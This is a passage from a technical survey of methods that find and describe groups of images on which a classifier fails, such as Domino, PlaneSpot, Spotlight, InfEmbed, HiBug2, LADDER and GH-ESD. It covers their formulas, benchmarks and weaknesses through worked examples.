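The algorithm doesn't have to ration labels, because someone has already labelled the whole collection. But it can't find white dogs in a collection that has none. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, call this a major limitation of their method, and it applies to all the other methods too.

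### Keeping the correct answers in

Clustering only the errors, without the pictures that the classifier got right, is simpler but misleading, as Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. Suppose a collection has 400 photographs of zebras with people, and the classifier gets 360 of them right. The 40 errors may form a cluster that a person would describe as "zebras with people". The classifier's accuracy on that cluster is zero, but its accuracy on all 400 photographs is 90%. If its accuracy on zebras without people is also 90%, then zebras with people are not a blind spot.

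The failure reports that Cabrera and colleagues collected had the same weakness, because they too covered only errors. Some recent methods still group only errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) does this for classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "has wings", and then predict the label from those concepts. It clusters the errors by their concept scores, which helps to show which concept went wrong, but the groups alone don't give an error rate.

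### Domino's mixture model

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the best-known slice discovery method, is designed to find groups of errors and name them. It takes its embeddings from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures and places pictures and phrases in the same space, so a photograph of a white dog lies near the words "a white dog". Domino needs only the predictions of the classifier under study.

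If the embeddings are long, Domino first compresses them to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the pictures differ most. It then assumes that every picture belongs to one of 25 hidden slices. Each slice has a typical position and spread in the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predicted labels. Domino looks for the slices that make the observed data most probable, by maximising

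Σ_i log Σ_j P(slice j) · P(embedding_i | j) · P(label_i | j)^γ · P(prediction_i | j)^γ

The outer sum runs over pictures and the inner one over slices. The search alternates between estimating which slice each picture belongs to and re-estimating what each slice looks like.

The weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. A small γ produces slices of pictures that look alike but that the classifier may handle well, while a large γ produces slices that share one kind of error but may have little else in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues use 10 and advise users to lower it if the slices look incoherent and raise it if they contain few errors.

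An invented example shows why the weight has to be so large. Suppose two slices are the same size. One is mostly white cats, and 5% of its pictures have the true label "dog". The other is mostly white dogs, and 95% have that label. The classifier calls everything in both slices "cat". A new picture of a white dog looks a little more like the cats, so each of the 128 coordinates of its embedding is 10% more probable under the cat slice. Multiplied together, these differences favour the cat slice by about 200,000 to 1, while the true label favours the dog slice by only 19 to 1. With γ = 1, the picture therefore goes into the cat slice. With γ = 10, the true label favours the dog slice by 19¹⁰ to 1, or about 6 trillion to 1, so the picture goes there instead.

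Such a large weight partly brings back the problem with the zebras. Domino starts its search from slices that each come almost entirely from one cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts how often each true label received each predicted label. With γ at 10, the slices tend to stay that way. The zebras with people that the classifier got right may then end up in a different slice from the ones it got wrong, so the error rate within either slice is a poor estimate of the error rate on all zebras with people.

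Domino chooses which slices to show by comparing each slice's mix of predicted labels with its mix of true labels and adding up the absolute differences. For the slice of white dogs, the predictions are 100% "cat" and the true labels are 5% "cat" and 95% "dog", so the score is 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.9 out of a possible 2. The score can miss errors that cancel out. If half the pictures in a slice were cats classified as "dog" and the other half were dogs classified as "cat", the two mixes would be identical and the score would be zero, although every prediction was wrong. Slices that contain only one type of error avoid this problem, which is another reason for a large γ.

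### Naming the slices

CLIP embeds text and pictures in the same space, so Domino can describe a slice by finding a phrase near it. Domino averages the embeddings of the pictures in the slice, subtracts the average embedding for the slice's most common class, and takes the dot product of the result with the embedding of each phrase in a long list. The phrase with the largest dot product becomes the description.

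Subtracting the class average keeps the class name from always scoring highest. Suppose the space has only two coordinates, one for "dog" and one for "white", and the slice's average is (0.8, 0.6). The phrase "dog" at (1, 0) then scores 0.8, and "white" at (0, 1) scores 0.6. If the average for all dogs is (0.8, 0.1), subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5), so "dog" scores 0 and "white" scores 0.5.

The description can only be as good as the list it is chosen from. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues made the list by putting "a photo of" before each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia. For celebrity faces, they used a language model to fill the gaps in about thirty templates, and for chest X-rays they used doctors' reports. A list built from single words works reasonably well for white dogs, but it has no entry for a dog seen from behind through a fence.

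*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a newer version without a fixed list. This version subtracts the class average from every picture before clustering, so that the clusters depend less on the main object and more on its surroundings. It then combines several pictures from each cluster into a collage and prompts a model that can write about images to describe the cluster in five words, most important first.

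### A benchmark of planted errors

Earlier researchers had mostly judged slices by looking at them. Eyuboglu and colleagues wanted to count successes, so they built 1,235 test cases, each with a dataset, a classifier trained on it and a known slice on which the classifier's accuracy was at least 10 points lower than elsewhere. Of these, 984 used everyday photographs or faces, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. They planted the errors in three ways:

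- **Rare slices.** A subgroup made up only 1–10% of its class in the training data.
- **Correlation slices.** The label went together with something irrelevant, as with colour in the cat and dog pictures. The slice consists of the pictures that break the pattern.
- **Noisy-label slices.** Up to 30% of a subgroup's training labels were wrong.

The main measure, precision-at-10, is the fraction of a discovered slice's ten best-fitting pictures that belong to the planted slice. If a method returns several slices, only the one that best matches the planted slice is scored, so the method gets credit if any of them is right.

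Domino identified the planted slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For natural images, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among the thousands of phrases on the list in 35% of cases with rare slices, 41% with correlation slices and 39% with noisy labels. The name was in the top ten in about half of the cases or slightly more.

These results are good for a method that isn't told what to look for, but Domino still missed nearly two-thirds of the slices. Some of these misses may be counted unfairly, because a trained classifier can have real blind spots besides the planted one, and a method gets no credit for finding them. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated classifiers whose remaining errors were random, and the scores were often higher. On the other hand, ten correct pictures are enough for a perfect score, even if the slice leaves out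 most of the blind spot.

The mixture model made the greatest difference on rare and noisy-label slices. With the same CLIP embeddings, its precision on natural images was 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method. On correlation slices, it did worse than a much simpler method that split the images by confusion-matrix cell and used no embedding. This makes sense if the shortcut causes most of the errors. A developer who opened the folder of dogs that the colour-biased classifier labelled "cat" would see mostly white dogs, so that folder is worth looking through before trying a more complicated method.

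### PlaneSpot and the order of the list

Plumb and colleagues designed PlaneSpot around the idea that clustering is easier with fewer dimensions. It processes images from one true class at a time and uses the classifier's own representation instead of CLIP's. A method called scvis compresses each image's representation to two numbers, which serve as coordinates on a map where similar images are close together. PlaneSpot rescales both numbers to run from 0 to 1.

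PlaneSpot then adds a third coordinate, the classifier's confidence in the true class multiplied by a small weight (0.025 in the experiments). The confidence in "dog" is 0.05 for the invented white dog, which the classifier called a cat at 0.95, and 0.45 for the grey dog. Unlike Domino's formula, which uses only the predicted label, PlaneSpot can therefore distinguish confident errors from less confident ones. It then groups the pictures with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes each cluster as an oval cloud of points, and chooses the number of clusters with a standard criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra clusters.

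Eyuboglu and colleagues had tried something similar, adding each picture's loss (a penalty for a wrong or unconfident answer) to its embedding as one more number. This often failed, probably because one number among hundreds had too little influence on the clusters. PlaneSpot makes the idea work by reducing the embedding to two dimensions. When Plumb and colleagues planted blind spots in classifiers of simple drawings, PlaneSpot found 85% of them using two dimensions and 53% using sixteen. In a smaller set of trials, it found 95% with the confidence coordinate and 57% without it.

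PlaneSpot ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. Here is an invented class with 1,220 pictures:

| Group | Pictures | Errors | Error rate | Rate × errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White dogs | 20 | 18 | 90% | 16.2 |
| Dogs indoors | 200 | 60 | 30% | 18.0 |
| Dogs on grass | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 6.4 |

Ranking by error rate would put the 20 white dogs first, and in a large collection it would fill the top of the list with tiny groups whose high error rates may be due to chance. Ranking by the number of errors would put the dogs on grass first, although the classifier handles them well. Ranking by the product of the two puts the dogs indoors first, with the white dogs close behind.

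But the product does not compare a group with the rest of its class. If the classifier made 160 errors on the dogs on grass instead of 80, that group would score 25.6 and move to the top, even though its 16% error rate would be below the 19.5% rate for the whole class. Anyone who uses this ranking should also check the error rates.

### Clusters, spotlights and trees

GEORGE, an earlier method, also clusters each class in the classifier's learned representation. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) built it mainly to improve training, but its first step is slice discovery. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, they give a good argument for using the classifier's own representation. The classifier's final answer depends only on that representation, so if white dogs and black dogs were distributed identically in it, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. If it is less accurate on white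 dogs, the two distributions must differ, and the larger the gap in accuracy, the easier the two groups are to separate.

Standard clustering often missed small groups, even well-separated ones. GEORGE therefore splits each class into more clusters than seem necessary and keeps only the extra clusters that look genuine. Before clustering, it compresses the representation with UMAP, another method for drawing maps of similar items.

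GEORGE's most interesting find came from a classifier that separates malignant from benign skin lesions. Its overall AUC was 0.957, but many of the benign pictures contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE split the benign pictures without a patch into distinct clusters. In one cluster, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. The researchers had not set out to find this group. The AUC for the biopsied lesions was only 0.875. Doctors had found these lesions hard too, so part of the gap may be impossible to close, but users of the classifier would still want to know about it.

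GEORGE divides up every picture in a class. Spotlight, by d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, instead looks for one region at a time where the classifier does badly. The region has a centre and a width, and each picture gets a weight that falls with its distance from the centre:

weight = max(1 − τ · distance², 0)

A larger τ makes the region narrower. The algorithm adjusts the centre and τ to maximise the weighted average loss. Loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, so the invented white dog has a loss of 3.0 and the grey dog 0.8. Spotlight therefore favours confident errors. Without a minimum size, the region would shrink onto the single worst picture, so d'Eon and colleagues require the weights to add up to at least a set fraction of the collection, which is 2% for images. After finding one region, the algorithm reduces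 the losses of the pictures in it and searches again.

The researchers tried Spotlight on a classifier that predicts gender from photos of faces. The first five regions it found contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or hidden faces, Black people in poor light, and Asian people. Spotlight had not used the dataset's age and race labels, which confirmed that the regions differed in age and race. The faces within each of GEORGE's worst clusters on the same data appeared to share little except their gender label. However, the researchers judged this by eye, and they describe their results on chest X-rays as more ambiguous.

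Spotlight can group errors from several classes together. On ImageNet, one of its regions contained many kinds of tools and another contained many breeds of dog. In these regions, the classifier recognised the general category but confused its members. A method that clusters each class separately cannot put such errors in one group.

In both methods, a group is a region of the embedding space, and a person has to work out what the region means. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) presents Barlow, which looks for individual features that predict errors. It takes these features from a second network, trained so that small changes to the pixels do not alter its predictions. The features of such robust networks are usually easier to visualise. For each class, Barlow picks the 20 features most informative about whether the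 classifier will fail and builds a decision tree that applies at most three tests to each image, such as whether feature 1456 is below 0.36.

A person then has to work out what feature 1456 represents. Barlow shows the pictures in which the feature is strongest, heatmaps of where it is active, and versions of the pictures altered to strengthen it. These suggested that the feature was the buckle on a purse. The classifier, a standard ResNet-50, got 31% of all purses wrong and 42% of those with a low value for the feature. That group contained 64% of the errors on purses. These figures imply that the group made up nearly half of all purses and that the error rate on the rest was about 21%, so the classifier was about twice as likely to get a purse wrong if it had no visible buckle.

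Singla and colleagues used ImageNet's training pictures for this because there are about 1,300 per class, compared with 50 in the validation set. Rules found on training pictures may describe new pictures less well. They ranked each group by its error rate times its share of all errors, which gives the same order as PlaneSpot's product within a class. In their automatic evaluation, they also required a group to have an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the class average and contain more than a fifth of the errors. These requirements would exclude the dogs on grass.

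They also tested whether people could interpret the features. On average, crowd workers found it easy to describe more than 800 of 1,200 visualised features and were confident in their descriptions. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners each examined two classes, and ten could describe the features for both. The others sometimes found a feature that mixed two things, such as sky and wires. So people can usually name a feature, but nobody checked whether the names were right or whether the named things caused the errors.

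### Grouping errors by their cause

A classifier can get similar-looking pictures wrong for different reasons. Wang and colleagues therefore define a coherent slice as one whose errors are "wrong for the same reason", and look for that reason in the training data. Their method, InfEmbed, uses influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test picture would change if one training picture were removed and the classifier retrained. It groups test pictures when the same training pictures raise or lower the loss on them.

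A list of influences has one number for every training picture, which is too many to cluster easily. InfEmbed compresses the list into an embedding of about 100 numbers per picture. The dot product of a training picture's embedding and a test picture's approximates the first picture's influence on the second. Ordinary k-means clustering then forms the groups. In a variant, the user sets a minimum group size and a maximum accuracy instead of the number of groups, and the algorithm keeps splitting the collection until it finds groups that meet both conditions.

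If only the classifier's last layer counts, the similarity between two pictures takes a simple form:

similarity = [(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′]

Here x is a picture's learned representation, y its true label written as ones and zeros, and p the classifier's probabilities. The first bracket measures whether the classifier makes the same mistake on both pictures, and the second whether it represents them alike. Suppose the classifier gives a white dog a 0.95 probability of being a cat. With "cat" listed first, y is (0, 1) and p is (0.95, 0.05), so y − p is (−0.95, 0.95). Two such dogs give 1.8 in the first bracket. One such dog and a white cat that the classifier correctly labels with probability 0.99 give −0.02. InfEmbed would therefore separate the dog from the cat even if the classifier represented them identically, and it has no weight like Domino's γ to tune.

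Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on Domino's own benchmark, again with precision-at-10:

| Planted error | Photographs: Domino | Photographs: InfEmbed | X-rays: Domino | X-rays: InfEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare slice | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Correlation slice | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Noisy labels | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

InfEmbed also did best on two of the three kinds of planted error in the brain recordings. But it uses the training data and the inside of the classifier, while Domino uses only predictions. All three kinds of planted error come from the training data, which gives InfEmbed an advantage it might not have with errors caused by, say, a new type of camera.

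Errors with the same cause can seem unrelated. One slice from ImageNet mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. Wang and colleagues found that the training images that most increased the loss on this slice all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. A person who saw only the slice would have struggled to describe it, and an embedding based on what images mean would probably have separated the snakes from the clocks.

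Wang and colleagues also planted a tag, stripes or blur in every training X-ray of one age group and left the test X-rays unchanged. InfEmbed found the resulting errors, and about 80% of the most harmful training X-rays came from that age group. This identifies the right part of the training data, but because every training X-ray in that group carried the planted signal, it doesn't show whether the signal or something else about the age group was responsible. They leave that judgement to the user.

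### The classifier's embedding or someone else's

The methods differ most in where they get their embeddings:

| Method | Source of the embedding | Numbers per picture when grouping |
|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | classifier under study | usually one or two |
| Spotlight | classifier under study | all, often 512 |
| PlaneSpot | classifier under study | two, plus confidence |
| InfEmbed | classifier and its training data | about 100 |
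| Barlow | separate robust network | 20 selected features |
| Domino | CLIP or a similar network | up to 128 after compression |

If the classifier has kept only colour, white dogs are easy to find in its own representation because they lie far from the black dogs within the class "dog". Grouping is harder when the classifier treats two different things alike. Suppose it responds to whiteness anywhere in the picture and also mislabels black dogs in snow. Its representation may put these next to the white dogs, and a person looking at the group will see white dogs mixed with black dogs in snow.

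Sohoni and colleagues had a similar problem with a classifier that separates blond from non-blond celebrities. It did badly on blond men, who made up 6% of the blond faces. GEORGE's closest cluster contained 88% of the blond men, but they made up only 14% of the cluster. By these figures, the cluster held more than a third of all the blond faces, so someone looking through it would mostly have seen women. The argument about separation guarantees only that a group with low accuracy is partly separate from the others, which was not enough here. When Sohoni and colleagues replaced the classifier's representation with embeddings from BiT, a network trained on a large collection of other images, the best cluster contained 68% of the blond men, and they made up 93% of it.

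An outside network, however, has no information about the classifier's mistakes and groups pictures by the features it learned to distinguish. It might group dogs by breed or background, which would scatter the white dogs over a dozen groups with slightly raised error rates. On Sohoni and colleagues' other three datasets, of birds, handwritten digits and skin lesions, BiT gave worse final results than the classifier's own representation. *GH-ESD* (2025) argues more generally that the slices found by methods such as Domino are regions of an embedding space and need not match any concept a person would recognise.

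Domino's benchmark helps to explain when each choice works. With trained classifiers on natural images, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own representation by nearly 15 points of precision. CLIP's lead was much smaller for correlation slices, and on X-rays the classifier's own representation was competitive for these slices. A classifier that relies on a shortcut has to represent it, which makes the shortcut easy to find in the classifier's representation, but it need not represent a rare subgroup that it never learned to tell apart. This fits most of what Sohoni and colleagues found, since the bird and skin pictures both contained shortcuts (the background and the coloured patch).

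The outside network also needs training on the relevant kind of image. CLIP was trained mainly on web data, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained separate networks on chest X-rays and their reports. Plumb and colleagues found that Domino detected 64% of planted blind spots in simple drawings when it used CLIP and 80% when it used the classifier's own representation. Domino with CLIP did worse than Spotlight on the drawings but better on everyday photographs. Researchers now often use CLIP for every method they compare. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), for example, does so in its main image experiments, even for Spotlight and PlaneSpot, which were designed for the classifier's own representation.

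A developer can't know in advance whether the errors come from a shortcut or a neglected subgroup. Once the labels exist, running a method on both kinds of embedding takes little extra work, and each may reveal groups that the other misses.

Clustering can also produce a mixed group when the embedding separates the errors. Plumb and colleagues looked at ten classifiers for which PlaneSpot had merged different planted blind spots into one group. In eight of them, the blind spots were clearly separate on the two-dimensional map, but the clustering had joined them. The researchers suggest giving people the map and letting them draw the groups themselves.

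## Describing error groups in words

A folder of thirty misclassified dog pictures is hard to act on without a description of what they have in common. With a description such as "dogs with white coats", a developer can search for more pictures like them and warn users that the classifier can't handle such pictures.

Domino and similar methods find a group first and then look for words that fit it. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) calls this "slice-then-tag". It can turn up errors that nobody thought of, but the words may make no sense. *HiBug2* gives the example "a photo of setup by banana". The alternative, "tag-then-slice", is to list attributes such as coat colour and background, record them for every picture, and search the combinations for high error. This gives readable descriptions, but only of errors that the listed attributes can express.

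### Pandora's readable rules

*Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) tested Pandora, an early system of the second kind, on a program that captions photographs. One part of the program detects words that fit the picture, a second turns these words into 500 likely captions without using the picture, and a third picks the best one. Crowd workers judged whether each caption for 1,000 photographs was good enough to describe the picture to a visually impaired person. They were satisfied with 57.8% of the captions.

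Pandora uses two kinds of features. Content features are the objects and activities in the photograph, and component features record how accurate or confident each part of the program was. Either kind can come from people or from the program itself. To produce the human version of the content features, workers correct the detected words by deleting mistakes and adding anything a caption should mention.

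Pandora sorts the photographs into clusters (30 in this experiment) by the objects they show and fits a decision tree to each cluster. A person can read each branch of the tree as a rule. One rule was that captions of kitchens often fail if someone in the picture is standing.

Comparing the human and machine features also showed that the program could describe baseball well but sometimes detected it where there was none. Captions were satisfactory for 80% of the photographs that workers' words put in the baseball cluster, but for only 63% of those that the detector's words put there. Similarly, the detector reported a cat in 20% of the photographs, although only 3.8% had one.

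A single tree for all the photographs, using the workers' content features, predicted 59.7% of the workers' verdicts, only slightly more than the 57.8% from always guessing "satisfactory". Separate trees for the clusters predicted 75.6%, but some of that improvement comes from knowing the cluster. For the ten clusters with published figures, always guessing the cluster's more common verdict would be right 71% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the trees. The clusters also average only 33 photographs each, so many of the rules must be based on a few cases.

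The rule about standing shows why someone has to look at the pictures behind a rule. When Nushi and colleagues looked at them, they concluded that the word "standing" was too general. People preferred captions that mentioned cooking or preparing food. A developer who took the rule literally might have collected more photographs of people standing in kitchens, which would not have addressed that complaint.

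### A direction for each class

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, find the error pattern first and describe it afterwards. They embed held-out labelled pictures with CLIP. For each class, they then fit a linear support vector machine, whose flat boundary separates the pictures that the classifier got right from those it got wrong. An embedding x gets the score

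h(x) = w · x + b

where b is a constant and w is the direction at right angles to the boundary. The lower the score, the harder the picture is likely to be for the classifier.

The same direction can rank captions. The method takes a plain caption for the class, such as "a photo of a dog", with embedding r, and a list of more specific ones, such as "a photo of a white dog", each with its own embedding c. It scores only what the specific caption adds, rescaled to length 1:

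d = (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

The caption with the lowest h(d) becomes the description.

Suppose the space has only two coordinates, one for "dog" and one for "white". The plain caption is at (1, 0), "white dog" at (0.8, 0.6) and "black dog" at (0.8, −0.6). Subtracting the plain caption and rescaling gives (−0.32, 0.95) for "white dog" and (−0.32, −0.95) for "black dog". If the classifier fails on white dogs, w might be (0, −1) and b might be 0.3. "White dog" then scores −0.65 and "black dog" scores 1.25, so the method picks "white dog".

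Unlike Domino, this method does not need a group of pictures to describe. It also learns from the pictures the classifier got right, which helps prevent false alarms like the one about zebras with people.

Jain and colleagues first tested the method on a classifier that judges whether a face is old or young. Its training set had four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test pictures but 89% of those that the method flagged as errors. In another test, they took 20 broad categories with five subtypes each and made one subtype rare in each category. The method ranked the caption for the rare subtype first in 80% of the categories and in the top two in 95%. These are good results, but the method had only five captions to choose from, so guessing would have scored 20% and 40%.

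The method also found patterns that nobody had planted, such as white cats on grass. For X-rays without fluid around the lungs, the flagged images looked blurrier and darker. The researchers suspected that this had to do with the patient's position. The clearer type of X-ray requires the patient to stand, and the other type, called AP, accounted for 38% of the class, 55% of the errors and 60% of the flagged images. These figures imply an error rate of about 18% on AP images and 9% on the others. People supplied the description of this group from what they saw and what they knew about radiography. The method flagged 28% of the class although the classifier got only 13% wrong, so more than half of the flagged images were not errors.

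A single direction per class can capture only the main pattern. If the classifier fails on both white dogs and dogs behind fences, the direction will be a compromise between the two. Jain and colleagues leave this problem to later work, along with better ways to produce the candidate captions.

### Searching combinations of attributes

HiBug2 starts with attributes proposed by a language model that can read images. The same group's earlier system, HiBug, asked a language model for attributes in general terms and got overlapping values. Its values for a person's age included "young", "teens" and "12", so pictures of similar people could end up in different slices. The attributes also mostly described the main object and ignored the background.

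To avoid this, HiBug2 uses separate prompts for the main object, the background and the picture as a whole, including its sharpness and lighting. It also prompts the language model to describe how pairs of pictures differ and to name features that could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. It then fixes a list of tags for each attribute, such as "standing" and "lying down" for pose, and the language model assigns every picture one tag per attribute. A slice is any combination of tags, and HiBug2 reports the slices on which the classifier does much worse than it does overall.

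The number of combinations grows very quickly. With n attributes of m tags each, there are C(n, k) · m^k slices that combine k attributes, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attributes out of n. For 20 attributes with four tags each:

| Attributes combined | Ways to choose them | Tag combinations for each | Possible slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 2 | 190 | 16 | 3,040 |
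| 3 | 1,140 | 64 | 72,960 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 256 | 1,240,320 |

There are about 95 trillion (5²⁰) possible combinations of tags, counting every length, because each of the 20 attributes can take one of four tags or be left out.

HiBug2 makes the search manageable by dropping slices with fewer than ten pictures. Adding a tag to a description can never increase the number of pictures that fit it, so if only seven pictures show white dogs on boats, the search can skip white dogs on boats at night and every other extension. HiBug2 builds each longer description from shorter ones it has kept. It can't use low or high accuracy to rule out longer descriptions in the same way, because accuracy can rise or fall when a description gets longer.

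HiBug2's search was about 115 times faster than checking every combination separately for three attributes, and 510 times faster for four. A simpler search that built up the combinations step by step, without dropping small slices, already saved most of that time, but HiBug2 was still 12 times faster than the simpler search for three attributes and 7 times faster for four. Tagging usually takes over 95% of the running time. The whole process takes about half an hour for 10,000 pictures, with 50 requests running in parallel.

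Chen and colleagues tested three models on five kinds of bear from ImageNet, including teddy bears. They counted the combinations of three tags on which a model's accuracy was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy. They found 1,086 for a standard ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, the last two both trained on images and text. ResNet18 tended to misclassify white teddy bears as polar bears if they weren't holding anything. BLIP tended to misclassify black bears as sloth bears if the picture included something man-made, such as a zoo fence.

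The 499 slices do not each represent a separate fault in CLIP, because slices can overlap. "White sitting teddy bears" and "white teddy bears indoors" may contain largely the same pictures, and when the researchers retrained ResNet18 on one slice, its accuracy on overlapping slices rose slightly too. Some slices may also be due to chance. A ten-picture slice qualifies if the classifier gets six or fewer pictures right, and a classifier with 80% accuracy will do that on about 12% of random sets of ten. A search through tens of thousands of combinations could produce many such slices.

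Long descriptions can still be useful. *PRIME* (2023), another method that tags pictures first, found that some severe failures appear only when several tags occur together. The method keeps a tag in a description only if removing that tag would give a group that is easier for the model. HiBug2 similarly discards any slice on which the model does better than on the broader slice it came from.

HiBug2 can also suggest failures that the dataset doesn't contain. It can replace a tag in a known error slice with a similar tag, or ask the language model which combinations of tags are likely to confuse a classifier, without telling it anything about the classifier being tested. The second method worked better on bears, where accuracy was 18.4% lower than overall for its suggestions and 7.6% lower for those from the first.

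### When the tags are wrong

Chen and colleagues expect occasional wrong tags to do little harm because they barely change a slice's average. This is reasonable for common attributes but not for rare ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 dogs are white and that the classifier gets 90% of the white dogs and 10% of the others wrong. A tagger recognises 90% of the white dogs but also calls 5% of the others white. It then puts the tag on 18 white dogs and 49 others, so the error rate in the tagged group is

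(18 × 0.9 + 49 × 0.1) / 67 = 31%

The error rate for all 1,000 dogs is 11.6%. The tagged group's error rate is slightly less than 20 points higher, so HiBug2's threshold would miss a blind spot with a true error rate of 90%.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, show how to correct for this. Let p be the share of tagged pictures that really have the attribute and q the share of untagged pictures that really lack it. Then

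true error = (q · error among tagged − (1 − p) · error among untagged) / (p + q − 1)

In the example, p is 0.269, q is 0.998, and the two error rates are 0.315 and 0.102. The formula gives 0.90, the correct answer.

But someone has to measure p and q, for example by checking a sample of the tags by hand. The formula also assumes that the classifier is no more likely to fail on pictures with wrong tags than on similar pictures with right ones. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true. A distant or half-hidden pedestrian, for instance, can be hard for both the tagger and the model under test. Their tagger, CLIP, had done well on celebrity portraits in earlier work but worse on pedestrians in street scenes.

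### From captions to hypotheses

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to interpret evidence about the classifier's errors. It needs the classifier, labelled pictures and a large set of sentences about similar pictures, such as captions or radiologists' reports. The sentences don't have to describe the labelled pictures.

For each class, LADDER maps the classifier's representations of pictures into a space shared with text. It averages the mapped representations of the correctly classified pictures, subtracts the average for the misclassified ones, and retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences closest to the difference. These sentences should mention things that the correctly classified pictures have and the others lack. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, receives the sentences but no pictures and generates hypotheses, each with several test sentences. LADDER then scores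 every picture by its similarity to the test sentences. If the error rate on low-scoring pictures is at least 10 points higher than for the whole class, LADDER labels them an error slice.

For the dogs, the retrieved sentences would mostly mention black dogs, and the hypothesis would be that the classifier relies on a black coat to recognize a dog. The slice would then be all dogs without black coats, including brown dogs.

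On the chest X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had studied, LADDER identified the chest drain as the attribute that affected the classifier's accuracy, without a radiologist labelling any drains. It estimated accuracy on collapsed lungs at about 98% with a drain and 31% without. The 31% is probably too low, because the paper's repair experiments give 60.3% for patients without a drain before any repair. LADDER judged whether a drain was present from the classifier's own representation, so its scores may partly reflect how strongly the classifier responds to a collapsed lung. The classifier's reliance on drains is still a real weakness, but measuring the gap accurately requires drain labels that don't depend on the classifier.

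Ghosh and colleagues also gave the language model the records stored with each mammogram. The model listed age and a display setting as possible factors, neither of which would normally appear in a caption. Accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients over 70 and the rest, and by 10 points between two values of the display setting.

LADDER found planted slices more precisely than Domino in the LADDER paper's tests, with the largest gains on medical images. But *GH-ESD* lists published results in which Domino did better on two standard datasets of birds and faces. LADDER also depends on good text. For everyday photographs, captions written by a language model worked about as well as the standard captions, but for X-rays, real reports worked better. If no sentence mentions the feature that matters, the language model has no basis for the right hypothesis.

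### Failures that depend on relations

A list of tags can show that a photograph contains a bicycle and that something is hiding part of it, but not that a person is hiding the bicycle. These relations matter especially in object detection, where a model draws boxes around objects, and in segmentation, where it outlines them. *GH-ESD*, from researchers at Apple, therefore uses whole sentences as hypotheses and applies them to individual objects.

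The sentences come from two sources. One language model gets a short description of the task and lists reasons why a model might fail at it. Another describes regions of actual pictures, and the method turns recurring features of these descriptions into further hypotheses. A model that reads images then answers whether each object fits each hypothesis. Its raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" give a matching score between 0 and 1:

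match = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If a hypothesis is right, errors should become more frequent as objects match it more closely. The method sorts the objects with match scores above 0.5, fits straight lines to successive stretches of the list, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope of more than 0.2 in error per unit of match. It kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected the hypothesis about very distant cars, whose errors showed no consistent trend.

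To evaluate the method, the researchers built GESD, a benchmark of about 12,000 photographs. They ran four detectors and one segmentation model on the photographs, and three experienced researchers described 42 kinds of failure among the errors. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the descriptions. On detection, 73% of the method's ten best matches belonged to the right kind of failure, compared with 63% for HiBug2. On segmentation, the figure was 80.5%.

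GH-ESD also returned a much shorter list than HiBug2, with 102 hypotheses compared with 3,666 slices. GH-ESD's hypotheses covered 90% of the benchmark's failures, and 74% of the hypotheses matched a failure. HiBug2's slices covered 71% of the failures, and 36% of the slices matched one. The comparison may favour GH-ESD somewhat, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model that helped write its hypotheses, also judged which descriptions matched. The benchmark is also tidier than real data, because its makers replaced every prediction outside the 42 kinds of failure with the correct answer.

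General knowledge again helped more than the pictures did. Hypotheses based on the task description alone scored 62%, those based on the pictures alone 21%, and those based on both 73%. The language model's list of hypotheses is much like the hunches of the Beat the Machine players, and the test is supposed to remove the wrong hypotheses.

That test is unreliable on small samples. Suppose a stretch contains five objects with matches of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, and the model gets only the last one wrong. The fitted line has a slope of 4, which is 20 times the threshold, although a single error is very weak evidence. The researchers also tried requiring a statistically significant rank correlation. That test would reject this case and did just as well on the benchmark, so it seems the better choice.

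### Classifiers built on named concepts

All of these methods describe a classifier without examining its internals, so their descriptions may have nothing to do with how it reached its answer. *CB-SLICE* avoids this problem by working only with concept bottleneck models, whose labels depend entirely on the named concepts they predict. An investigator can change one concept and see how the label changes.

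CB-SLICE groups the errors using only the concepts whose values most affect the label. It then lists the concepts that most define each group. For each of these concepts, it shows whether the model predicted it as present and whether that prediction was right.

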